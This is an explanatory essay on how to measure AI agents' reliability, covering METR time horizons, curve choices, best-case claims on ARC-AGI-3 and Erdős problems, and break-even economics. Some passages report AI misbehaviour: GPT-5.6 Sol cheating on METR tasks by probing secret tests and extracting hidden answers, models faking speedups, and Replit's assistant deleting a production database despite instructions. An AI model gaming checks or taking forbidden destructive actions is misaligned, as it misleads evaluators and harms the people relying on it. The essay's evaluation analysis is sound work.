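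METR tried a version of the curve with a "reliability ceiling" that multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even the easiest task fails once in 200 attempts. For a model with h of 16 hours and a slope of 1, the ceiling shortens the 80% horizon by only six minutes, from 4 hours to 3 hours 54 minutes, but it halves the 99% horizon, from 9.7 minutes to 4.8. If the ceiling were below 99%, there would be no 99% horizon, however long the 50% horizon became. METR's expectation therefore depends on rare failures continuing to become rarer. That is a reasonable guess, but METR hasn't measured it, and Marcus has no measurements showing that progress at 99% is slower.

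### What a 50% horizon implies about 80% and 99%

Anyone who wants a 99% figure now has to extend a curve beyond the data. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed a simple way to do so in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He drew on survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. Suppose that, for every minute of human work in a task, an agent runs the same small risk of making a mistake that ruins the whole attempt. This risk is called the hazard rate. If the agent gets through each minute with probability s, its chance of completing a task of t minutes is:

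S(t) = s^t

Doubling the length of the task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The 50% horizon, T50, works like the half-life of a radioactive substance:

S(t) = (1/2)^(t / T50)

To find the horizon Tp for another success rate p, set S(Tp) equal to p and take logarithms of both sides:

Tp / T50 = ln(p) / ln(0.5)

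For 80% this gives −0.223 / −0.693, or 0.32. As a check, three stretches of work that each have an 80% chance of success have a 51% chance of all succeeding, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For 99% the ratio is −0.01005 / −0.693, or about 1/69. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5.2 hours and a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes.

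Ord suggested that a constant hazard could arise because long tasks consist of many steps, all of which have to go right, and agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. He already noticed that people didn't fit the model. The human testers had a success rate of about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half. Twelve hours is eight times as long, so a constant hazard would leave them with a success rate of 0.4%, but they were still above 20%. (Ord's text gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the value after four half-lives, not eight.)

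In February 2026 he concluded that AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate either. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits the evidence to Gus Hamilton, who had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve called a Weibull distribution:

S(t) = (1/2)^((t / T50)^k)

The shape parameter k describes how the hazard changes. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's original one. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every AI model and clustered around 0.6, while his estimate for humans was about 0.37. The ratio between horizons becomes:

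Tp / T50 = (ln(p) / ln(0.5))^(1/k)

With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.15 of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is less than a thousandth of it. For an AI model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, that means about 2.4 hours at 80% and 50 seconds at 99%. The corrected hazard model predicts higher success than a constant hazard on tasks longer than the 50% horizon, and lower success on shorter ones. It gives the same AI model a 35% chance on a 32-hour task instead of 25%, and an 88% chance on a one-hour task instead of 96%.

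A declining hazard doesn't necessarily mean that agents make fewer mistakes later in a task. METR's scores record whether a run passed, but not when it went wrong, so Ord and Hamilton have to infer the hazard by comparing short tasks with long ones. Ord had pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of tasks could produce the same pattern. If some kinds of work carry a higher risk per minute than others, the average curve flattens at longer lengths because most of the remaining successes come from the safer kinds. In METR's results, GPT-5 always passed some tasks near its horizon and always failed others, which suggests that the suite contains such a mixture. If so, a firm that gives an agent only the safer kinds of work could get 99% reliability on much longer tasks than the overall curve implies.

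As a partial check on the two models, the table compares METR's 80% figures with what each model predicts from the 50% horizon. The rows come from different versions of METR's suite, so the figures are best compared within each row.

| AI model | 50% horizon | METR's 80% horizon | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 19 min | 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 1 h 33 min | 44 min |
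| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 h | about 1 h 10 min | 3 h 51 min | 1 h 49 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 h | about 4 h | at least 5.2 h | at least 2.4 h |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet falls between the two predictions, as does Mythos if its 50% horizon is close to 16 hours. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 fall below both. These results don't refute the Weibull curve, because METR's 80% horizons also depend on an assumed curve. METR found that other reasonable curves could make the 80% horizons of recent models up to twice as long. Doubling the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 would put it between the two predictions.

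The choice of curve matters far more at 99%, as the results for a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours show:

| Assumed curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5.2 hours | 14 minutes |
| METR's logistic curve, slope 1 | 4 hours | 10 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 (typical AI model) | 2.4 hours | 50 seconds |
| Weibull, k = 0.37 (humans) | 45 minutes | 0.6 seconds |

All four curves give the same task length at a 50% success rate, but they diverge as the required rate rises. The task lengths given by the constant-hazard and AI-shaped Weibull curves differ by a factor of about two at 80% and about 17 at 99%. It is hard to tell from the data which is right, because the evidence at very high success rates is a few failures on very easy tasks, and some of those may be due to faults in the test. Hamilton found that the Weibull and METR's logistic curve fitted the data about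 equally well, with the logistic slightly ahead, but Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon was only a twentieth as long as the logistic's. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he regards horizons at 99% as deeply uncertain.

The human row gives reason to distrust all of these extrapolations. It implies that a person who completes half of all 16-hour projects becomes unreliable on any task longer than 0.6 seconds, which is absurd. METR's author says that human testers often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Such failures would lower success rates on easy tasks as well as hard ones, and may help explain this result. The 50-second figure for an AI agent could be misleading for similar reasons.

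### How far to trust the measurements

METR says the biggest source of uncertainty is which tasks happen to be in the suite. To measure this uncertainty, METR repeatedly draws random samples of its task families, tasks and runs, refits the curve each time, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. The range was 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Opus 4.5 and, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Two models can therefore have very different published horizons without one being clearly better than the other.

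The ranges are widest for the best models because there are few very long tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, adds in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the lengths of those tasks are more often guessed than measured. A handful of tasks can change a model's horizon substantially. When METR left out the tasks whose text was public, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. The model had done very well on five machine-learning research tasks from the RE-Bench benchmark, and leaving those out caused most of the drop. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR regards the scores as legitimate.

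METR has enlarged the suite twice in 2026. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger set of tasks, and the new values generally fell within the earlier ranges. That is reassuring, but the ranges were so wide that this was a lenient test. On November 20, METR published a second update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this update added tasks that are more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite.

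The longer tasks should help locate the upper end of the curve. The open-ended ones test abilities that a horizon measured on automatically scored tasks can miss. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff judged none of the results useful, so the models failed the peak standard as well as the dependable one on that task. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Some capabilities still continued to improve exponentially, so the update is much stronger evidence of continued progress on tasks with checkable answers than on tasks that require judgment.

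The choice of curve would affect the estimates even with more tasks. METR's formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole fitted curve. This raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. To measure the effect, METR recalculated the horizons as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours.

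When METR tried alternatives to its standard fit, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. Most of these changes stayed within the published ranges, but they suggest that the standard fit exaggerates the difference between the two standards. It probably overstates the 50% horizons that proponents can cite and understates the 80% horizons that skeptics can cite. An error in the fitting software also exaggerated the difference for recent models until METR corrected it in March 2026, which lowered their 50% horizons by up to 20%.

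A horizon also implies that equal multiples of task length are equal steps in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, estimating the relationship from the data instead. Difficulty for AI hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An agent that succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks may also do only slightly better on five-minute ones, so breaking its work into smaller pieces may not make each piece much more dependable.

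The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts by its testers were within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates were within a factor of four. METR probably overestimated the lengths of the longest tasks in the suite the most, which would inflate the horizons of the best models. A tentative correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40% under METR's usual curve.

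Counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, has the opposite effect. If someone gives up after five hours, that is some evidence that the task takes longer. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%. Many of the failures had nothing to do with difficulty, however, so it isn't clear that all of them should count. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times also widened the ranges for the models' horizons by 14%.

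It is harder to correct for testers who are consistently faster or slower than the workers a reader has in mind. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its peers. ErnestScribbler calculated that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between individual testers would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would change a 16-hour horizon to 7 hours or 37 hours.

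The doubling time was much less sensitive, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. An error that multiplies every human time by the same amount also multiplies every model's horizon by that amount, so the growth between models stays the same. But an error that grows with task length would change the doubling time. For example, if METR's testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, the measured times for those tasks would be too short, and the true doubling time could be shorter than the published one. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this and has asked METR for the data.

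## How to check what a best-case result shows

A time horizon draws on every run that an evaluator made, but a peak demonstration usually comes with much less information. A developer announces that a system has solved a famous problem or topped a leaderboard, and readers have to find out how it happened. In *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao writes the typical claim as a template: some AI tools, at some expense and with some level of human supervision, can do some research tasks with some success rate. Each "some" is a blank, and filling it in differently makes a different claim. The answers to seven questions fill in most of the blanks.

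### The seven questions

The first thing to check is how many attempts the system had. Under the usual 95% convention, one success in a single attempt, announced in advance, rules out success rates below 5%. At least one success in 100 attempts rules out only rates below about 0.05%. Even a second attempt can change a score. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro on 48 very hard mathematics problems. The model solved six problems in each run, but only four were solved both times, so its score was 13% on each run and 17% when a problem counted as solved if either run solved it.

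The next thing to check is who chose which results to report. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Tao described AI's record in mathematics as "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announcements of such successes "a numerator without a denominator". They also describe a project that did report the number of attempts. Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an agent on all 353 computer-checkable statements then available of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The agent resolved nine, a success rate of 2.5%. A developer can also select among models, settings and scoring rules, so a single reported run may still be the best of many.

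Cost helps separate a demonstration that something is possible from evidence that it is worth doing. The useful figure is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. The cost of the successful attempt alone leaves out the failures, which also have to be paid for because nobody knows beforehand which attempt will succeed.

A best-case result depends on the harness as well as the model. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% in a game environment that the harness builders knew and 0% in an unfamiliar one. The 97.1% therefore largely reflected how well people had understood that game. A harness that only gives the model a better memory is different because it contains nothing specific to the task.

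People can also help during a run, such as by suggesting an approach or picking the most promising draft. An evaluator can check how much this help mattered by trying to repeat the result without it. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve an open mathematics problem. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that three other models then solved the problem at least some of the time in Epoch's own testing software, which makes it less likely that Barreto and Price's prompting explains the original result.

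A model's answer may also have been published years earlier. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had found solutions that were already in the literature. This was evidence that it could search well, which is useful, but not that it could solve open problems. Witkin has a similar worry about METR's tasks, because 11 of the 35 task families he could trace had public solutions.

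The sixth question is who checked the result. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language whose software verifies every step, so nobody has to trust the model or its developer. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the open problem. Adamczewski and Bloom mention an Erdős problem about "density" for which an agent disproved one reading and proved another, while a third remains open.

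Independent referees can check results that a program can't. In the second round of First Proof, a project that tests AI on research problems with unpublished solutions, thirty experts reviewed 39 submissions without knowing who or what had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. A problem counted toward that total if any of four AI systems solved it, so the total may be higher than any one system's score.

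The final step is to find out whether the system cheated, since a passed check doesn't rule this out. METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. A success of this kind shows that the system can find loopholes, but not whether it could have done the task.

### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games without instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* in September 2026. It gives two main results for Astra, 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness.

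The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can carry notes from one move to the next but must decide what to write in them. The Provider Adapter harness uses features OpenAI designed for Astra. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense the conversation when it gets long.

ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the comparable figure because the shared interface allows a like-for-like comparison between companies. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported the earlier record, 30.2%, in July. ARC Prize had time to test Opus 5 only at its "high" reasoning setting. Astra scored 54.8% at its own "high" setting, so its lead was between 25 and 33 points, depending on which Astra run is used.

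OpenAI gave the 99.9% figure in its launch announcement. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports then compared it with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, the newer model scored 62.7%, which was already a large improvement.

Both of Astra's headline figures are the best of six reasoning settings. The choice of setting matters little with the Provider Adapter, where all six scores were between 96.7% and 99.9%. It matters much more on the Standard harness, where scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. The best Provider Adapter run cost about $18,800 and the best Standard run about $26,100, so the higher score with OpenAI's features did not come from extra computing.

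ARC Prize ran the tests itself, and nothing in its description of the adapter suggests that people had built in strategies for the games. The 99.9% result is therefore strong evidence that Astra, with the memory features OpenAI provides, can master unfamiliar games of this kind. It is poor evidence that Astra is better than a rival tested without equivalent features. It is also little evidence of how Astra would handle messier work, because the games, as ARC Prize points out, have fixed rules and closed-ended goals.

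### Astra on 68 open Erdős problems

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test whose design settles most of the seven questions in advance. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main online catalog of Erdős problems, chose 68 that he considered especially interesting and difficult, all unsolved as of August 2026. Five models each got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of Astra solved two problems, and the other four models solved none.

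Epoch also made less systematic attempts with the same version of Astra, using larger budgets and different setups. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems at least once, at a total cost of over $220,000.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
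| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Of the other 63 problems, 56 had between two and five completed attempts each. Those 172 attempts produced no solutions.

The result of two out of 68 estimates how often Astra solves a problem like these in one attempt at $300. The result of five out of 68 resembles pass@k, but k and the budget varied between problems, so Epoch doesn't count it as a score. A proponent can cite the five solved problems to show what Astra can solve, but someone deciding whether to spend $300 on another problem from the list should use the two-in-68 rate.

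The price of a solution varies even more. Astra's cheapest success cost $47. Including failures, the benchmark's budget comes to about $10,000 per solution, and the full campaign cost about $44,000 per problem solved. A mathematician who read only about the $47 success would badly underestimate the cost of solving a problem chosen in advance.

Even the score of two depends on Epoch's cost limit. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices when Epoch ran the test, so Epoch's software used an older model's prices, which were about half as high. As a result, failed attempts cost $545 to $572 each before they stopped. Astra also solved problem 1 during that run, but Epoch removed that solution from the score because its true cost was $405. With a budget of $500, the score would have been three out of 68.

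The repeated attempts show how consistently Astra solves each problem, which neither total does. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, so these successes were not luck. On Adamczewski and Bloom's initial reading, they included three distinct arguments for each problem. Astra's results on this set are fairly close to those of the split agent described earlier. It solves two problems consistently and three sometimes, and has never solved dozens of others. But four or six attempts are too few to rule out occasional failures.

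The solutions probably did not come from human guidance or copying, because nobody steered the attempts and the agent had no internet access, only an offline library of papers dated up to 2022. A separate copy of the checking software rejected any proof that changed the original statement or assumed extra axioms. People still need to establish how much new mathematics the solutions contain.

### GPT-5.6 Sol's three horizons

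When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated on the same harness. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
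|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the results to a bathroom scale that reads 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 pounds for the same person in boots. When results differ that much, it makes sense to question the method of measurement.

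When a model takes a shortcut, counting the run as a failure is right for an employer who wants the task done as specified. But it may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the work honestly. Counting such runs as successes gives the model credit for work it avoided. Discarding them is closest to Harding and Sharadin's rule of excluding runs in which the model wasn't trying to do the task. However, discarding them left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

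A bet that Sol would reach a 24-hour horizon would have lost under the standard rule and won under either alternative, even if both bettors agreed on what happened in every run. More runs under the same conditions might not have helped much, since Sol would probably have kept cheating on the same tasks. Clearer instructions might have helped, because METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat.

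METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. It judged from these that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's post. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### When a selected success is still full evidence

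If a developer hides failures, nobody else can estimate the success rate, but some claims don't depend on it. Suppose a lucky guess passes a check with probability q. In n attempts, including any the developer left out, the chance of at least one lucky pass is at most n × q. If that product is tiny, luck is a very unlikely explanation for the success.

On a multiple-choice question with four options, q is 25%, and a guesser with ten attempts has a 94% chance of being right at least once, so a correct answer picked from those ten is almost no evidence of capability. In the bookkeeping example, a guesser might produce a correct set of accounts once in a thousand tries, and would need about 700 attempts to have an even chance of at least one success.

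For a proof of an open problem, q is practically zero, because nobody writes a valid proof of a hard theorem by chance, even in a billion attempts. Astra's disproof of problem 1 therefore shows that the conjecture is false, whatever happened in the other attempts. It also refutes the claim that no such system could settle a problem of this caliber. It doesn't show how often Astra will solve such problems or what a single discovery is worth economically.

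The same arithmetic applies to errors in the check. If a program wrongly accepts one bad answer in 10,000, a developer who submits 10,000 bad answers has a 63% chance of getting at least one accepted. A system that looks for loopholes may need far fewer attempts. More attempts therefore require a stricter check. Epoch's proof checker is suitable partly because its designers expected deliberate cheating. A referee who reads only the most convincing of a thousand informal proofs has a harder job, because picking the most convincing proofs favors convincing mistakes as well as correct arguments.

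### When a low score misleads

Someone who discounts every impressive result can underestimate a model, because a low average may reflect weak elicitation, meaning the evaluators didn't get the model's best performance out of it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives an example from the month after METR's test of Sol. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products.

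The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. With both problems fixed, Sol scored about three times as high while producing a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but ARC Prize later found a large effect in its own tests of Astra. The low scores measured how well a model performs when it must keep everything important in its own notes, but they were a poor measure of how well Sol could play with the memory its users get.

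The Erdős test may also understate ability, because a model has to translate its argument into Lean within the budget. An OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, about the number of equal distances between points, with an ordinary proof of 18 pages. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the paper could cite. A model that found such a proof but ran out of money while formalizing it would score zero.

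More spending also helps. Four of Astra's 14 successful attempts in the table cost over $300. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by October 29, 2026, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Anyone who took September's 3% as the limit of what AI could soon do with these problems was too pessimistic, although the count doesn't show how much of the progress came from better models, larger budgets or human work.

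Elicitation can also become an excuse for any failure, since a better harness is always conceivable. A proponent who blames the harness should name the change that would help, commit to it before testing and let someone else test it on unfamiliar tasks. Duke's hand-built harness failed that kind of test, while the memory features passed it in ARC Prize's runs on games outside the public set. Until someone runs such a test, a low score is still the best estimate of performance under the conditions tried, but it is weak evidence of the limit of what the system can do. This matters most when evaluators look for a dangerous capability and fail to find it.

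## Which standard to use for economic impact

A firm deciding whether to use an agent rarely needs it to succeed on every attempt, but one impressive success is too little evidence to decide on. The success rate the firm needs depends on how much it costs to check whether an output is correct and how much damage an unnoticed failure does. That rate can be below 1% or above 99%.

### The break-even success rate

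Suppose a firm lets an agent try each job once, checks the result, and has a person do the job from scratch if the agent failed. Let r be the cost of a run, v the cost of the check, H the cost of the person, and p the agent's chance of success. The firm pays r and v every time but H only after a failure, so the average cost of a job is:

r + v + (1 − p) × H

The agent saves money if this is less than H, the cost of going straight to the person. Rearranging gives the break-even rule:

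p > (r + v) / H

Suppose a bookkeeper charges $400 for a month's accounts, a run of the bookkeeping agent costs $20, and an accountant can check the result for $50. The firm breaks even if the agent succeeds 17.5% of the time (70/400). If the agent gets half the months right, the firm pays $70 every month plus $400 for each month the agent gets wrong, or $270 a month on average. That saves about a third of the bookkeeping bill, even though the firm could never leave the agent unsupervised.

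If the accountant has to trace every receipt, the check might cost $300. The break-even rate is then 80%, and the same agent costs $520 a month, $120 more than the bookkeeper. Cheaper computing would hardly help, because even a free agent would have to succeed 75% of the time to break even.

The rule assumes that a failed attempt is worth nothing. Suppose instead that the bookkeeper can reuse enough of a failed attempt to finish the job for $300. With the $50 check, an agent that never got a month completely right would still bring the average cost down to $370. In such work, a success rate can leave out most of an agent's value. It can also overstate that value when fixing a bad draft takes longer than starting again.

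A firm can also rerun the agent when it fails. If failures are random, the agent needs 1/p attempts on average, so each correct set of accounts costs (r + v)/p, or $140 at a 50% success rate. The break-even rate is still 17.5%, but above it the firm saves more than it would without retrying. If the agent always fails on the same half of the accounts, a second attempt on those accounts wastes another $70.

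### Failures that nobody notices

In these examples the check catches every failure. Suppose instead that the $50 check misses one failure in ten, and that each missed failure costs the firm $5,000 in penalties and repairs. For the agent with a 50% success rate, the average cost of a job becomes:

| Item | Share of jobs | Cost when it happens | Average cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run and check | 100% | $70 | $70 |
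| Failure caught, bookkeeper redoes the job | 45% | $400 | $180 |
| Failure missed | 5% | $5,000 | $250 |
| Total | | | $500 |

The agent now costs $100 more than the bookkeeper, and half of that cost comes from one job in twenty. The break-even success rate has risen from 17.5% to about 62%. A better check would also solve the problem. If it missed only one failure in fifty, the average cost would fall to $316 even if the agent did not improve.

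Missed failures are a realistic worry because most failed attempts on Thinkingbox ended as though the agent had finished the job. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work at OpenAI that looks complete can also contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

Checking only an agent's final result can also miss safety violations. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes ShellBench, a test in which agents handle personal errands using emails, calendars, receipts and chats. In about 10% of the attempts that produced broadly the right result, the agent still broke at least one safety requirement. In one task, agents recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments 40.3% of the time. A person can reject a bad recommendation, but the same error would cost money if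 the agent could pay bills itself.

A failure can cost more than the job is worth. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* cites a case in which the software company Replit's AI assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. The paper's overall reliability score leaves out safety violations because an average could hide the fact that an agent causes a catastrophe 1% of the time. Similarly, a firm can put $5,000 into the break-even formula only if it has some reason to think that the worst failure won't cost far more, for example because the agent can't move money or delete records.

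### Assisted and unattended work

In assisted work, a person reviews what the agent produces. The firm saves labor when the agent succeeds, but the review limits how much it can save. Suppose the check catches every failure and consists entirely of human labor. The number of jobs that a given amount of human labor can complete, compared with people working alone, is then:

| Agent's success rate | With a $50 check | With a $300 check |
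|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 times as many | 0.8 times as many |
| 90% | 4.4 times as many | 1.2 times as many |
| 100% | 8 times as many | 1.3 times as many |

Even a perfect agent would increase output per worker by only a third if someone still had to spend $300 checking every result. Review would then be the bottleneck, and a better agent would help only if people trusted it enough to check less.

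Unattended work removes the bottleneck but exposes the firm to every failure. The average cost is r + (1 − p) × L, where L is the loss from a failure that nobody catches. With a loss of $5,000, an unattended agent beats the $400 bookkeeper if it succeeds more than 92.4% of the time. But the firm could do better still at that rate by keeping the $50 check. The savings from dropping a check that catches nine failures in ten exceed the added losses only above these rates:

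| Loss from an unnoticed failure | Success rate above which checking costs more than it saves |
|---|---|
| $500 | 44% |
| $5,000 | 98.8% |
| $100,000 | 99.94% |

Unattended work therefore doesn't always require dependable reliability. If an agent is labeling old files and a wrong label costs little, a firm may reasonably let a mediocre agent run unsupervised. The reliability requirement becomes demanding when failures are expensive, partly because the firm also has to verify that the agent meets it. By the rule of three, showing a 98.8% success rate would take about 250 straight successes, and showing 99.94% would take over 5,000.

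An agent can work unattended with a lower average success rate if its failures are predictable. If an agent always gets the same half of the firm's accounts right, and the firm knows which half, it can pay $20 for each of those and $400 for each of the others, an average of $210, with no checks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tests whether an agent's stated confidence separates its successes from its failures. If the agent expressed low confidence in most of the accounts it got wrong, an accountant could check only the low-confidence accounts.

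### Chains of steps

Many jobs consist of a series of steps that all have to go right. If each of 20 steps succeeds independently with probability q, the whole job succeeds with probability q^20:

| Success rate per step | Success rate for 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will fail nearly two in three 20-step jobs if it works alone, though that rate can seem dependable when someone is watching each step. This is the skeptics' best argument for high thresholds, since small differences in per-step reliability that hardly matter on a short task determine whether an agent can do a long one.

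Coey's *On Jaggedness* compares a chain of steps to an O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, because one weak step can spoil the rest. An agent that succeeds 99.9% of the time on each of 19 steps but only half the time on the twentieth will finish about 49% of its jobs. If a person takes over the weak step and does it nearly perfectly, the success rate rises to about 98%, so a firm may not need a better agent.

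The multiplication also assumes that nobody can correct a mistake before the end. If a program tests each step after the agent finishes it, and the agent repeats any step that fails, the agent needs about 21 steps' worth of work to complete the job at 95% per step. If the only test comes at the end and the agent starts over after each failure, it needs about 56. Testing each step therefore saves a lot of work when software can do it, but paying an accountant $50 for each of 20 checks would cost more than the bookkeeper.

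Coey expects firms to respond by redesigning work. They have an incentive to make jobs less messy and easier to divide, and to build new sequences from tasks at which AI does well compared with people. AI could then have a large economic effect before any agent could do today's jobs from start to finish. How quickly this happens depends on how hard the work is to reorganize. A sequence of separate tasks can also fail at the handoffs between them.

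### Discovery

Some results are worth having even if the agent finds them only once. Next month's accounts need another correct attempt, but anyone can reuse a proof, a faster algorithm or the design of a useful molecule. If a verified result is worth V, and each attempt costs r to run and v to check, repeated independent attempts pay when:

p > (r + v) / V

If an attempt and its check together cost $1,000 and a correct result is worth $1 million, a success rate of 0.1% is enough to break even. GPT-6 Astra's 3% success rate on FrontierMath Erdős would be far too low for bookkeeping, but it could be excellent for discovery if the results were valuable enough. The best-case standard fits discovery work well, provided the estimate of economic impact includes the cost of all the failures.

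An agent that makes many attempts needs a strict check on its results. If the agent finds a correct result once in 1,000 attempts and the check accepts 1% of the incorrect ones, the check will accept about ten wrong results for every right one.

Much research has no automatic check. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents were given the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, with thousands of dollars and six days to work on each. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. Some of the directions the agents proposed impressed the reviewers, but the agents soon abandoned them on the basis of low-quality or synthetic data. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Still, an expert had to judge each paper, so running the agent a thousand times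 and keeping the best paper would take a lot of expert time.

METR has proposed measuring the economics of this kind of work without choosing a success rate. Its "expenditure horizon", described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, is the budget at which an AI and a person achieve the same improvement. The AI is the better buy only below that budget. The calculation includes the costs of running the AI, computing for experiments and human labor, so it counts money spent on failed ideas.

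METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Over 82 recorded improvements, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each 1% of speedup took about 16 hours of human work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already highly optimized version.

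The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a speedup of about 1.5%. Human work to achieve the same speedup would have cost about $3,750 at METR's rate, so a run that spent its whole budget would have been poor value. The models also tried several shortcuts that faked an improvement, which is another reason to include verification in the cost.

The results show that AI can succeed at a task and still not be worth what it costs. They are weaker evidence about current AI, because METR tested only older models and the estimate of human costs is very uncertain. METR also didn't test people and AI working together, which is how most researchers use AI. A person who stopped the AI when its progress slowed might do better than either could alone, although METR has also found cases in which people did worse with AI than without it.

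### Comparing agents with people

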